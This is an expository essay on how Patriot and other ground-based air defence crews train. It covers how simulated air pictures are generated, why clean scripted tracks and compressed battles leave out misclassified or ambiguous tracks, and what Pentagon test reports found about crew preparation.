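# Scenario realism and rare events in air defence crew training

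## What air defence crews do and how they practise

Ground-based air defence protects troops, airfields, ports and cities from aircraft and missiles, using radars to find them and guns or guided missiles to destroy them. In the gun era, crews simply shot at whatever threatened them, with little coordination between guns. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) dates the modern form of the work to the mid-1950s, when long-range bombers and costly guided missiles changed the task. Commanders then had to pick the right unit to fire one or at most two missiles at each target while friendly fighters flew in the same sky. Computers have since taken over much of the sorting, and the crew's job has moved from operating the weapon toward watching a computer operate it and stepping in when it errs.

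The US Army's Patriot, which first reached units in January 1984, is a system of this kind. It began as an anti-aircraft weapon, and newer versions also engage ballistic and cruise missiles. According to CSIS's *Patriot*, a reference entry from a Washington think tank, 18 countries operate it. The US Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a handbook chapter from 2000, describes the firing unit, called a battery, as having one radar, eight launchers, a power plant and an engagement control station. The station is a shielded shelter on the back of a truck, and the people inside learn what is in the sky almost entirely from their screens and from voice and data links.

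Three soldiers make up the crew. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes their duties, based on interviews and observations carried out for the US Army between 2014 and 2016. The tactical control officer, typically a lieutenant or a warrant officer, runs the station and usually makes the decision to fire. This officer also has to protect friendly aircraft in the battery's sector and keep the system's air defence plans and airspace orders up to date. The tactical control assistant works at the second console, monitors the launchers and missiles, and presses the "engage" switch. The assistant is supposed to be a sergeant, but the researchers saw more junior soldiers in the role, including one private who filled it routinely. The communications operator, who is technically not an air defender, handles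 reports, logs critical actions and reminds the other two of things they may have missed.

A battery normally fights under a battalion, whose control centre has a tactical director and an assistant at two consoles. In the U.S. Army handbook, the battery's control officer and the battalion's tactical director use one voice circuit for intelligence, radar reporting and questions of identification, while their assistants use another for engagements.

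### From radar detection to launch

Patriot's radar covers only one sector, and the battalion's staff choose beforehand which way it faces. When an aircraft flies into that sector, the radar detects it and the computer in the control station opens a track, a running record of the object's position, speed, height and label. The crew sees the track as a symbol moving across a scope, and all the symbols together form the air picture. Operators have to call up further data through switches, tabs and tables. According to FlightGlobal, the crew in one engagement in 2003 was monitoring up to 50 tracks. Graves and colleagues often saw operators drawing diagrams and notes on the scope with a wax pencil, since the consoles leave almost no room for a checklist.

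By this stage, the crew has already made most of the changes it can, while starting up the system, mapping the radar's surroundings and loading the current orders.

The computer then compares the track with stored criteria to classify it as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's own emissions. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists flight profile and the lack of a reply to an electronic query among these criteria. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad in 2003 because they had to cover the many types available worldwide. Broader criteria detect more real missiles but also misclassify more aircraft that briefly fly like one.

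The crew sees the resulting label and can check it against the data. Experienced operators told Graves and colleagues that one warning sign is a "ballistic missile" that moves too slowly. The label can also change without any action by the crew, since a new flight path may no longer fit the criteria for the old label. Waiting can therefore give the crew more evidence, but it is dangerous if the object is a missile.

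Identification is a separate judgement about whose object it is, and the usual answers are friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. Much of the evidence comes from identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded radio signal that the equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer. The Ministry of Defence describes five modes of IFF that can work alone or in parallel, including the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. A correct encrypted answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft will also be silent if its transponder is broken or the battery lacks the right codes to query it. The newer Mode 5 includes a final query before weapon release that can get a reply even from a transponder in standby. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, says the purpose is to reduce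 friendly fire.

The crew has more to contribute to identification. An older U.S. Army manual describes automatic and manual identification modes for Patriot, which are set separately from the firing mode. In either mode, the computer works from what its sensors and data links supply. The crew may also know that friendly aircraft are due to return along a certain corridor, or may hear from the battalion that a track is friendly. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, assigns this use of outside information and context to humans.

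Classification (what kind of object a track is) and identification (whose it is) are harder to keep separate in the van than on paper. A missing IFF reply is evidence about whose object it is, but it also counts toward the judgement that the object is a missile. Once a track heading straight at the battery has been labelled an anti-radiation missile, there seems little reason to ask whose it is. A crew that mistakes the kind of object can therefore also mistake its allegiance without ever considering allegiance separately.

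If the track is now classified as hostile, the system matches it to a launcher. Earlier generations of weapons kept this logic in a separate command system, but Patriot's designers built part of it into the weapon so that operators could handle more threats at once. The crew can change the order in which it deals with threats, consult the battalion, or hold fire. It must also apply the rules of engagement, the orders that state when it may shoot and on whose authority, which can leave the crew very little latitude. After Patriot batteries twice shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, the US Air Force withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that as of 2017 it still held authority over every Patriot shot.

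When the officer decides to fire, the assistant switches the launchers from "standby" to "operate" and presses the switch. The computer sends the launch command, the radar picks up the outgoing missile, and a two-way data link guides it close to the target, which the missile's own seeker then acquires. The crew can still abort the missile in flight. In one of the 2003 shootdowns, the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

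### Automatic and semi-automatic engagement

That account describes semi-automatic mode, in which Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. The computer tracks, classifies and guides in much the same way in both modes, but a confused or slow crew fails to shoot in semi-automatic mode and lets the shot go ahead in automatic mode.

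Launchers in standby cannot fire, so keeping them there gives a crew a crude way to stop the system from firing in automatic mode. An order to make the launchers ready while a hostile track is on the screen is then, in effect, an order to fire.

The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) told units to use automatic mode against ballistic missiles because an operator has very limited time to decide once the system has classified a target as one. Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, accepts this for large missile attacks, in which operators who insisted on approving each shot could be overwhelmed. But he objects that engineers adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system designed to meet the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many ambiguous objects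 and the computer is much more likely to mistake one thing for another. Early guidance therefore told units not to use automatic mode, and the Army came to rely on it only after the 1991 Gulf War, in which batteries used it against Iraqi Scud missiles.

He also complains that the mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence the engagement logic while it runs. Semi-automatic and automatic engagement are about one level apart on the ten-level scale of automation that Hawley and colleagues take from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level five, which is close to semi-automatic engagement, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six, which is close to automatic engagement, the operator has a restricted time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out. The crew therefore has to find a reason to shoot in semi-automatic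 mode and a reason not to shoot in automatic mode.

### Supervisory control

Sheridan calls this sort of work supervisory control. People set goals for an automated process, monitor it and intervene when it goes wrong, while a computer directs events from moment to moment. The idea came from spaceflight, where signals take so long to reach a distant craft that controllers on the ground cannot steer it directly. Sheridan therefore proposed dividing control between them and the machines on board. A Patriot crew is in a similar position because events move too fast for it to direct each step. Writers on automation often describe such a crew as "on the loop" and a crew that must approve each action as "in the loop".

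According to Hawley and colleagues, automation leaves operators to monitor the process, intervene in it, learn from experience how it behaves, instruct the computer and plan ahead. The researcher Jens Rasmussen distinguished three levels of behaviour. Some acts, like entering a command, need only practised skill. Others follow a stored rule. When no rule fits, a person has to reason from an understanding of the situation. Automation takes over most of the skilled acts and many of the rule-following ones, so a larger share of the crew's remaining work involves cases that no rule covers.

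Laboratory work cited by Hawley and colleagues found that even highly motivated people struggle to keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. When something does happen, the operator has to work out quickly what the computer is doing and whether it is right. After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who had asked how to ensure crews were vigilant at the right moment, described the duty as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that a system whose crew lacks adequate training is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to, and he doubts that anyone knows what adequate training for this work would be.

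### The kinds of practice

Training starts in the classroom. At the time of the study by Graves and colleagues, an enlisted fire control operator took a 20-week course, and a warrant officer, who usually had years of Patriot experience, took a 35-week course. A new lieutenant, the person most likely to make the decision to fire, spent about 18 weeks in the basic officer course, and only a fraction of that concerned Patriot. Soldiers learn most of the crew's work later, in their units, where they work up through a series of graded drills called gunnery tables. A battery must keep at least two certified crews.

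Crew members practise individually on tabletop simulators, such as the Army's Reconfigurable Table Top Trainer, which runs air battles on ordinary computers. An embedded trainer is software that runs inside the operational equipment and puts simulated tracks on the crew's real consoles. Both need someone to write a scenario, the scripted set of tracks, messages and faults for one session.

Full-crew simulated battles add the people with whom the crew communicates. In the certification events that Graves and colleagues observed before overseas deployments, role-players acted as higher headquarters while crews fought three or four battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes. After every battle, observers and crew discussed the crew's actions in an after-action review. In live flying, real aircraft fly past the battery's radar, so the crew works with real returns and IFF replies but does not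 launch at the aircraft.

Crews learn very little from combat compared with practice, because combat is so rare. Patriot made 11 engagements in the opening phase of the 2003 Iraq war, and two of those destroyed friendly aircraft. Most crews are most familiar with the air traffic that scenario writers create for them. The Ministry of Defence found that the crew that shot down a British Tornado had been fully trained, but that this training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and not on identifying false alarms. A crew that has to judge within a minute whether a track's label is wrong will rely partly on how often such labels have been wrong before, and nearly all of that experience comes from practice. The tracks used in practice therefore affect what crews expect.

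## How a simulated air picture is made and what it leaves out

A simulated air battle starts as a script. Its author lists the objects that will fly, such as four bombers, a ballistic missile and a friendly fighter returning home, and gives each a starting point, route, speed and time to appear. During the session, the simulation moves the objects along their routes and continuously records their positions. Engineers call this record ground truth. It contains no errors because it defines where each object is in the simulated world.

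Simulators often pass ground truth to one another in short standard messages. *Retrofitting Simulation Systems with Adaptive Learning to Personalize Training* (Lenz, Cambata and Spain, 2025) describes a trainer for tank crews in which these messages carry each vehicle's position and orientation, the shots fired and the condition of enemy targets.

A radar, by contrast, sends out pulses and receives echoes mixed with noise, jamming and reflections from hills and weather. Its processors pick out the echoes that probably come from real objects. Tracking software joins successive detections into a track and estimates the object's speed and heading, and the computer then labels and displays the track. Mistakes can enter at every step. Noise can start a false track, the tracking software can split one aircraft into two or swap the tracks of two aircraft that cross, and a bad speed estimate can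 lead the computer to misclassify a track.

A trainer's designers must decide where in this chain to insert the simulated objects. The system's own software handles everything after that point, and the designers must imitate everything before it or leave it out. The most thorough method is to feed artificial echoes into the radar's receiver. A cheaper method is a sensor model, a program that takes ground truth and calculates what the radar would have reported, including random position errors, missed detections and false detections. Direct injection is cheaper still, and with this method the simulation writes finished tracks into the system's files or straight onto the display.

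When tracks are injected directly, each object has exactly one track, in exactly the right place, for as long as the script keeps it in the air. False tracks, duplicates and failed IFF replies appear only if someone scripts them. Misclassification depends on whether the tracks enter before or after the classification software. If they enter before it, the software may still mislabel an aircraft whose scripted path happens to meet the criteria for a missile. If they enter after it, the scenario author assigns the labels, so any wrong label comes from the author.

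Clean tracks suit beginners, who gain little from false tracks while they are still learning what the switches do. They also help an instructor compare two crews fairly, since both can face the same picture. But a crew that has only seen clean tracks has never had a reason to ask whether a track represents a real object.

### A friendly jet that descends like a missile

Suppose that a friendly jet dives toward an airfield beside the battery at an angle of 27 degrees. Suppose also that the classification software labels a fast track an anti-radiation missile if it heads for the radar at more than 30 degrees and has not answered an IFF query. (These figures are only illustrative, since the real criteria are secret.)

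With a sensor model, the tracking software estimates the dive angle from a series of slightly wrong positions. If the errors in that estimate follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four degrees, a single estimate will exceed 30 degrees about 23 percent of the time. Real tracking software smooths its estimates over several updates, which lowers the chance, but the smoothed estimate can still exceed 30 degrees for a few seconds. The model also determines whether the jet's IFF reply gets through. If the reply fails while the angle estimate is too high, the system labels the jet a missile, even though nobody scripted the error. On the next run, the error may come later in the dive or not at all.

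With direct injection, the dive angle is exactly 27 degrees at every update and the IFF entry reads "friendly" throughout, so the crew sees a friendly aircraft returning home. A scenario author who wants a misclassification can steepen the dive to 32 degrees and delete the IFF reply. The classification software will then produce the wrong label by itself, at the same moment in every run.

If the simulated tracks enter after the classification software, the scenario author also has to choose which wrong label to show, when it appears and whether it is later corrected. A hurried author may change the label and leave the rest of the data alone, so that the "missile" cruises at a jet's steady speed. A crew that opens the right table will notice the mismatch at once and may conclude that misclassified tracks are easy to spot.

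The case is plausible. Graves and colleagues note that in 2003 Patriot misclassified a British Tornado as an incoming anti-radiation missile and shot it down.

However, a sensor model does not guarantee that crews will meet such cases. If its programmers assumed that every transponder works, the jet will always reply. The programmers are then making choices that the scenario's author would otherwise make, but theirs affect every scenario, and instructors are less likely to notice them.

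### What is known about the trainers

According to the U.S. Army field manual chapter *Training Devices and Aerial Targets*, Patriot battery and battalion crews use the embedded trainer to practise detection, identification and engagement under electronic countermeasures such as jamming. Jamming acts on the radar, so the software must imitate some of its effects. The Army does not publicly state whether the software models the radar or alters the picture on the screen.

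The chapter also covers the Patriot Conduct of Fire Trainer, a classroom machine that runs the embedded trainer's software on eight replica consoles. One instructor station controls the consoles, and the machine can simulate up to four battalions. The Army lists no radar among its parts. If it has none, the simulated objects must enter somewhere after the point where the antenna would be, and the same software probably inserts them at a similar point in a real control station.

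The Reconfigurable Table Top Trainer has two 30-inch screens that imitate Patriot's touch panels. In *Modernize the System*, Weirauch quotes Scott Gavin of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, explaining that the trainer uses a subset of the weapon's operational software so that updates reach both without a gap. Gavin did not specify whether that subset includes the classification software. If it does, the trainer can reproduce the weapon's own mistakes whenever a scripted path triggers them, but if it includes only displays and controls, the scenario has to supply the labels. Graves and colleagues met two civilian employees of the Air Defense School who maintained the trainer's software and built custom training packages for units, so at least some of the content depended on what a few specialists chose to include.

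In full-crew simulated battles, the people running the simulation can make up for a missing sensor model. At the certification events that Graves and colleagues observed, the simulation operators were retired Patriot warrant officers and sergeants. They could introduce a new problem at short notice when an evaluator asked for one, and they changed scenarios in response to what crews said over the radio. An experienced operator can time an error to cause the most trouble, which a random-number generator cannot do. But operators can introduce only the errors they have seen or can imagine.

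*Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center* (Calfee, 2003) describes a US Navy program with a more explicit equipment stage. The program represents the ship's radar, electronic signal detector, IFF equipment and data links separately, as friendly, hostile and neutral aircraft fly over the Arabian Gulf. Users can vary the weather and the number of aircraft. The program also simulates the air defence team of a cruiser equipped with Aegis, the Navy's radar and missile system, including attributes such as skill, experience and fatigue, so no real crew sits at a console. Calfee intended training teams to use the program's logs to reconstruct how a chain of errors developed, then write scenarios for real crews around it.

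Secrecy accounts for some of the gaps. Graves and colleagues examined scenarios from the table-top trainer and the full-crew battles, but classification restrictions meant they could use them only as models for their own. The Pentagon's testers face similar limits on what they publish. DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)* reports that the office's April 2025 assessment of that new Army radar is classified. Patriot's trainers may therefore imitate its sensors better than the public descriptions suggest.

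### Two kinds of fidelity

To train a crew to judge doubtful tracks, a simulator needs to reproduce the decision the crew would face in the field. The cues must conflict as they do there, the crew must have the same information and time, and both shooting and waiting must carry a real chance of being wrong. People often call a simulator realistic because its consoles, switches and sounds resemble the real ones, but this physical fidelity matters less for such judgements.

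A training device can closely match a weapon physically without reproducing all of its functions. The U.S. Army's handling trainer for the Stinger, a shoulder-fired missile, has the weapon's size, weight and appearance but gives no identification friend or foe (IFF) responses. A gunner can learn to lift and aim with it but can't practise judging what an IFF reply, or the lack of one, means.

*Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994) described the opposite approach. His team's research simulator ran on a PC, and researchers could rearrange its displays freely. The displays did not need to resemble any console in service, but the simulator evaluated threats and assigned weapons using a version of the logic in an existing Army command system.

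After building a desktop program, the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer, Graves and colleagues similarly concluded that training in judgement may not require a high-fidelity simulation of a classified system as long as the scenarios reproduce the problems that arise in using it. Experts they interviewed gave examples of these problems, including an enemy track that merges with a friendly one and a track with plainly bad data. Crews can practise such problems on a laptop, but they can also train for years with an embedded trainer on their real consoles and never encounter one.

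Physical details still matter when they affect the crew's decision. A Patriot crew spends seconds searching tabs and tables for a track's data, so a simulator that shows speed and height beside every symbol makes the task easier than it really is.

Real equipment can even be a poor place to start. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) doubt that embedded training on operational equipment suits every phase of learning. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's argument that a learner can move gradually from simple situations to harder ones on a manual system, whereas an automated system tends to do either all of the work or none of it, so the learner mostly watches.

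They also argue that a simulator helps only if it gives people relevant practice with feedback, and they object to treating simulators as training in themselves. They quote earlier research on training, which held that "the scenario is the curriculum". The Army bought new simulators after the 2003 shootdowns. Sherman (2012), in *Simulator helps ADA students train for fight*, reported that students at Fort Sill had begun using a Patriot simulator called the Cognitive Air Defense Training System, which the Army presented as a response to the lessons of that war. If Hawley and colleagues are right, its value for teaching crews to handle doubtful tracks would depend mostly on the scenarios instructors ran on it.

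### Why normal training falls short in extreme situations

Better sensor models and more careful scripts would still leave a gap. In 1986, Rasmussen gave three reasons why normal training and operation may not build the skills people need in extreme situations, and Hawley and colleagues apply that work to air defence.

The most basic reason a simulated air picture leaves out some faults is that nobody knows about them. A sensor model contains only the errors its programmers knew about. If the real radar produces false tracks under a combination of terrain and nearby transmitters that no unit has yet encountered, the model will not reproduce them and no scenario author will script them.

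Rasmussen also pointed out that people may foresee a fault without knowing how it will affect the system's behaviour. Engineers might expect two neighbouring radars to interfere with each other, for instance, but not know whether crews would see extra tracks, missing tracks or wrong labels. A scenario author who scripts the fault has to guess, and crews may learn to look for the wrong sign. Testing can reduce this guesswork. Hawley and colleagues want testers to push the automation beyond the point where it performs reliably and find out why it fails. They also want crews to train on the failures that testing reveals.

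Finally, repetition makes an abnormal event routine. After 2003, an obvious step for a scenario author was to add a friendly jet labelled as an anti-radiation missile. Crews that meet this jet every month will learn to recognise it and carry out the correct drill, but they may be no better prepared for a friendly drone that the system misclassifies as a cruise missile. Hawley and colleagues warn that trainers tend to treat each known anomaly as an isolated fault, already dealt with, when it is one example of a larger class. The problem is probably worst with direct injection, because the scripted error looks the same each time. A sensor model at least varies the error's timing and appearance.

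### Errors from combining radars

Networks add another stage to the chain. The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) connects radars and launchers that previously could not share data, and combines the radars' reports into one track per object. In a test that Breaking Defense (2020) described, IBCS linked two Patriot radars, two Sentinel radars and three launchers, among other elements, across 50 kilometres of desert. Jamming shut down one of its seven relays, and the network had to work around the loss.

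To combine reports from two radars, the software has to estimate whether they show the same aircraft. A simple rule is to merge two reports if measurement error could explain the distance between them. Suppose each radar's position error has a standard deviation of 50 metres. The difference between two reports of one aircraft then has a standard deviation of about 71 metres (50 times the square root of 2), so a rule that allows three standard deviations merges any reports within about 210 metres of each other.

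This rule can create duplicate tracks for one aircraft or merge separate aircraft into one track. If one radar is 0.3 degrees out of alignment, it misplaces an aircraft 60 kilometres away by about 310 metres, and the crew sees two tracks. If two jets fly 150 metres apart, the crew may see only one track, and if one jet is friendly and the other hostile, any single label will be wrong for one of them. A looser rule produces fewer duplicates but more false mergers.

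DOT&E reported errors of this kind after soldiers tried out IBCS in 2016. For most of a phase of three 72-hour missions, workstations showed multiple false tracks while only one target aircraft was flying, and operators often struggled to pick out the tracks of interest. IBCS also had significant problems with dual tracks when it exchanged data over Link 16, a military data network. In surveys, 40 percent of the operators reported poor training in how to employ the system.

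The software was immature at the time, and the Army has kept testing it. A missile flight on 2 October 2025 concluded a follow-on operational test, according to the DVIDS military news release *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*. The 2016 results are therefore weak evidence of how often false tracks appear now. But any network that merges reports involves a trade-off between duplicates and false mergers.

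A trainer that injects one finished track per object cannot produce either error by itself, however well it models a single radar. To do so, it would have to generate separate reports for each radar, with that radar's own misalignment and delays, and let the network's real software combine them. Crews would also need to learn how the radars affect one another. In 2018 Todd South of *Army Times* quoted William Lamb of Northrop Grumman, which develops IBCS, complaining that training still focused on the individual weapon system.

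The Army does not appear to have published an account of how its IBCS trainers generate tracks. The closest recent evidence is in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which describes simulations used to test the Sentinel A4, a new radar that can feed the network. The radar's operational tests rely on simulated air battles that testers cannot reproduce with real aircraft and threats. Its developers still have to verify, validate and accredit the simulation tools, which includes comparing their output with results from physical tests. A crew trainer built on such tools would need the same comparison, which would also have to cover how often duplicates and false tracks appear on the operators' screens.

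## What crews have been observed to practise

The most direct public evidence on what Patriot crews practise comes from Graves and colleagues. They were looking for weaknesses in how new crews learned to make decisions, so that their desktop trainer could address them. They interviewed 25 trainers and leaders at the Air Defense School at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, and 30 more from operational units and the headquarters that certify them. They also watched two battalions go through certification before overseas missions. These observations are probably more reliable than the interviews, since trainers may describe a programme as they would like it to run.

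The Army's certification team consists of its own staff, experienced soldiers from Patriot battalions, and the retired specialists who operate the simulation. An event can last up to two weeks, and some include a break in which the unit works alone on its weaknesses. Each day, the battalion's control centre and the crews of at least three batteries took part in three or four compressed battles, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes.

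These battles contained more than hostile missiles. They were modelled on the real enemy and friendly forces the unit could expect to meet on its mission, and on the terrain, airspace and rules of engagement of the place where it was going. In some, crews had to cope with degraded equipment or communications, and in others they wore protective suits against chemical, nuclear and similar hazards. Evaluators also added novel but plausible situations to challenge the crews.

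### How often crews had to make a decision

Despite this variety, Graves and colleagues seldom saw a crew make what they considered a true decision, one that required the crew to analyse and evaluate information and work out a solution rather than recall and apply a procedure. Apart from setting and changing priorities, such decisions came up once or twice a day, or in about every other battle.

At that rate, a crew faced one decision for every 40 to 90 minutes of simulated fighting, and an event with ten full days of battles would supply 10 to 20 decisions. Probably only some of these concerned tracks whose label or allegiance was in doubt, because the experts Graves and colleagues interviewed also counted equipment faults and launcher reloading among the situations that call for judgement. A crew could plausibly finish certification having judged only a handful of doubtful tracks.

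Crews spent most of the remaining time preparing the system, working its switches and tabs, updating its files as orders changed and carrying out standard procedures. The researchers saw a similar emphasis in gunnery drills and in the units' own training.

The rate is a rough estimate from two events, and the scenarios may not be its only cause. A realistic simulation of a mission with restrictive rules of engagement would leave the crew little to decide. But a headquarters that approves each shot still relies partly on the crew's report of the track, so the crew needs to practise questioning a track's label even when someone else has the authority to fire.

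### Reruns

When a crew performed poorly, the evaluators ran the same scenario again, or a close variation of it. Graves and colleagues noticed that crew members then tended to repeat their earlier steps rather than look for a new solution. The goal was to perform the scenario correctly, not necessarily to understand why the steps were correct or how the lesson might apply elsewhere.

Rerunning a battle makes sense after a procedural mistake, but much less sense after a mistake of judgement. A crew that forgot to bring its launchers to "operate" should repeat the sequence until it remembers. But if a crew fires on a friendly jet that the system has labelled a missile, and the evaluator repeats the same battle, the crew already knows that the track coming from the north in the twelfth minute is a jet. It holds fire and passes, and the evaluator cannot tell whether anyone read the track's speed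 and height correctly or just remembered the answer.

Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, estimated that a scenario loses its training value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees begin to recognise and "game" it. The estimate comes from experience with Patriot training, not from an experiment, so the exact number matters little. The practical difficulty is supplying enough new scenarios. A crew that fights two simulated battles a week would need about 35 a year to stay within the limit.

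The certification team could avoid some of this problem because its operators changed battles as they went along and its evaluators discussed each one with the crew. A battery training by itself usually has neither advantage.

### What soldiers said about their own training

Soldiers in another unit gave a more favourable account. Before trying out the new trainer at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, 20 members of an air defence brigade answered questions about the Patriot training they had already received. Fourteen said it "often" or "always" required them to analyse information to counter misclassified tracks. Three said it did so occasionally, and three said never.

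Surprisingly, fewer of them reported regular practice against a heavy attack on their own position. Eleven said they often or always trained to counter a coordinated attempt to suppress their battery, and five said they never did. If these answers are accurate, the brigade did not simply neglect training on wrong labels in favour of large raids.

These results should be treated with caution because the sample was small and came from a single brigade. More than half of the participants had been in their current assignment for six months or less, and none was a lieutenant, although lieutenants often make the decision to fire. Soldiers might also have counted following a checklist for a bad track as analysis, whereas Graves and colleagues would have called it procedure. In the same survey, 15 of the 20 said their unit's engagement training often or always focused on remembering and understanding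 procedures. The researchers thought the brigade's commanders might have emphasised judgement more than other commanders did, but could not check because they had not watched its training.

The observations and the survey do not establish what proportion of tracks in Patriot scenarios are friendly, ambiguous or false, and none of the public accounts discussed here gives a count. An enemy and friendly order of battle shows that the scenario's author had friendly aircraft available, but not how many flew in a given battle or whether any behaved in a way that could mislead a crew.

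### What compression removes

Graves and colleagues regarded compressed practice as an advantage. They estimated that a soldier in ordinary service might take many years to meet the kinds of problem they had collected, and they designed their trainer to present several in one sitting. A crew that practised in real time would spend most of an expensive simulator session waiting.

Waiting is a large part of the real job. Crews on continuous operations work eight-hour shifts, but a day of certification battles totals one to three hours of simulated fighting. Scenario authors mainly leave out the hours when nothing hostile happens.

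Cutting the hours without an attack from a scenario changes the mix of tracks, even if the attack itself is realistic. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 friendly aircraft an hour cross a battery's sector and one enemy missile arrives during an eight-hour shift. The crew sees 320 friendly tracks and one hostile track, so about 0.3 percent of the tracks are hostile. A scenario that reproduces only the half hour around the attack contains 20 friendly tracks and the same missile, which raises the hostile share to nearly 5 percent. Adding nine more missiles to make the battle demanding raises it to a third, even though the half hour still has all its friendly traffic.

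Compression also lets the crew know when to pay attention. A crew starting a 30-minute certification battle knows that it will be attacked within that time. On a real watch, the same crew may have seen six hours of routine traffic and have no reason to expect the next track to be different. Many of these battles also end after about half an hour, which is around when attention to a quiet display starts to fail.

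Long watches may also teach a crew what is normal. Over several weeks, operators might learn that a tanker aircraft crosses the sector every evening, or that one ridge produces false tracks in certain weather. This local knowledge helps them notice when a track is out of place. A scenario's author can put such facts in a briefing, but then the crew reads them instead of learning them from the screen.

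Units on deployment spend quiet hours tracking real aircraft, but they seldom see a difficult track, cannot request one, and rarely learn afterwards whether they judged it correctly. Simulated battles include difficult tracks and a discussion afterwards, but not the long watch. The published accounts of certification describe no exercise that combined all three.

### The Pentagon's findings on Patriot training

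DOT&E has criticised the preparation of Patriot crews in a series of trials that accompanied new versions of the system's software, which the Army calls Post-Deployment Builds (PDBs). The Army developed PDB-6 largely to correct problems that surfaced in the 2003 war. DOT&E found that PDB-6 increased some operators' workload and that some operations required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

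From autumn 2005 to summer 2006, Hawley and Mares had watched the test unit prepare for that trial. The unit was completing its training events, but individuals and crews were not meeting their performance objectives. A record of completed events would have overstated their readiness.

With the next version, PDB-6.5, DOT&E concluded that Patriot had become too complex for its operators' capabilities and training. After the trial of PDB-7, on which it issued a classified report in April 2013, DOT&E wrote that training "remains inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements". In the mid-2010s it added that there was no money to fix the problem and that the programme's managers had accepted the risk to the coming operational test.

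The PDB-8 test ended in November 2017, and DOT&E again judged the training inadequate for complex engagements. A year later it described the result as a continuation of "long-standing shortfalls" in reliability and training, along with new problems in how well the equipment suited its users.

The criticism appears in many annual reports, but counting them would overstate the evidence because several, including one from DOT&E that preceded the PDB-8 test, repeat the result of the PDB-7 trial. The finding rests on four trials over roughly a decade. Their results are consistent, and a single weak unit or bad year could not easily explain them.

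It is less clear what the crews were unprepared for, because the public reports do not define "complex engagement". The term could cover a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder, but it could equally mean a raid by several types of missile at once, in which case crews might need more practice against heavy attack. DOT&E's findings support the view that Patriot training was too easy, but they do not establish that it included too few friendly or ambiguous tracks.

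The office specifically recommended that the Army test Patriot in joint and coalition exercises with large numbers of different aircraft types, use test units with a typical range of skill, and launch targets unannounced within longer time windows. A crew that knows roughly when a target will appear is much like one in a compressed battle. In the PDB-8 flight tests, Patriot intercepted all five targets, four ballistic missiles and one cruise missile, but the Army had postponed a test against an aircraft using countermeasures. Crews could therefore perform well against known missiles and still be poorly prepared for airspace crowded with aircraft.

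Flight mission simulators, which connect simulated targets to real Patriot hardware, could be used to practise in a crowded sky. In its assessment of tests in 2004 and 2005, DOT&E called for these simulators so that testers could test a whole battalion against realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. It expected them to help with training too. But the Army had only one for the PDB-6 trial, and DOT&E reported that the Army could not test a battalion properly until it acquired a second. Two simulators, which testers also needed, could not have given every Patriot crew regular practice.

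The 2018 assessment appears to be the latest public assessment of Patriot training. DOT&E lists a December 2023 report on a trial of PDB-8.1 but does not seem to have published a summary of its findings about crews. In *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, which covers the IBCS network, DOT&E states that it assessed the adequacy of training and refers readers to a classified report for the details. A year later, it left that evaluation unchanged. DOT&E also assessed Patriot's replacement radar in trials from July to December 2024, but the public account gives results only on reliability and set-up times, not on operator training. It is therefore unclear whether crews have become much better prepared since 2018.

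### Evidence from outside Patriot

Public evidence on other forces is thinner and mostly concerns how they organise training, with little about the tracks shown to crews. Hawley and Mares summarise more than ten years of US Navy research conducted after the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The Navy concluded that good decisions depend on an accurate understanding of the situation, which requires deep technical and tactical expertise. It also concluded that training for its Aegis air defence system had to develop the ability to adapt when routine drills do not fit, and that ships had to train whole teams as well as individuals. These conclusions concern what training should achieve and do not show how many airliners or silent transponders Navy crews met in training afterwards.

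Israeli Patriot crews take much longer to qualify than American ones. Hawley and Mares report that an Israeli officer needed at least 31 months of training, alternating with service in a unit, to become fully certified as a tactical control officer. The American battalion whose programme they describe expected its soldiers to reach the highest level of crew certification within 270 days of arrival. Air traffic controllers who handle long-distance flights in the United States took 28 to 40 months to qualify, most of it as apprentices at the centre where they would work.

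Longer training gives trainees more chances to meet unusual tracks, but an officer could also spend 31 months on the same few raids. The Israeli figure comes without a description of the scenarios, so it shows only that another user of the same weapon thought the job took far longer to learn.

A trainer can include an IFF function and still leave out ambiguity. *Low Altitude Air Defense Training System* (Surdu, Harrington and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype for the shoulder-fired Stinger missile that lets gunners take part in large exercises with real aircraft. When a gunner presses the identification button, the software works out which aircraft the launcher is pointing at, looks up whether it is friendly or hostile, and plays the matching tone. As described, the tone is always correct. A gunner would learn the valuable habit of querying an aircraft before shooting, but would have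 no reason to learn that a friendly aircraft can fail to reply.

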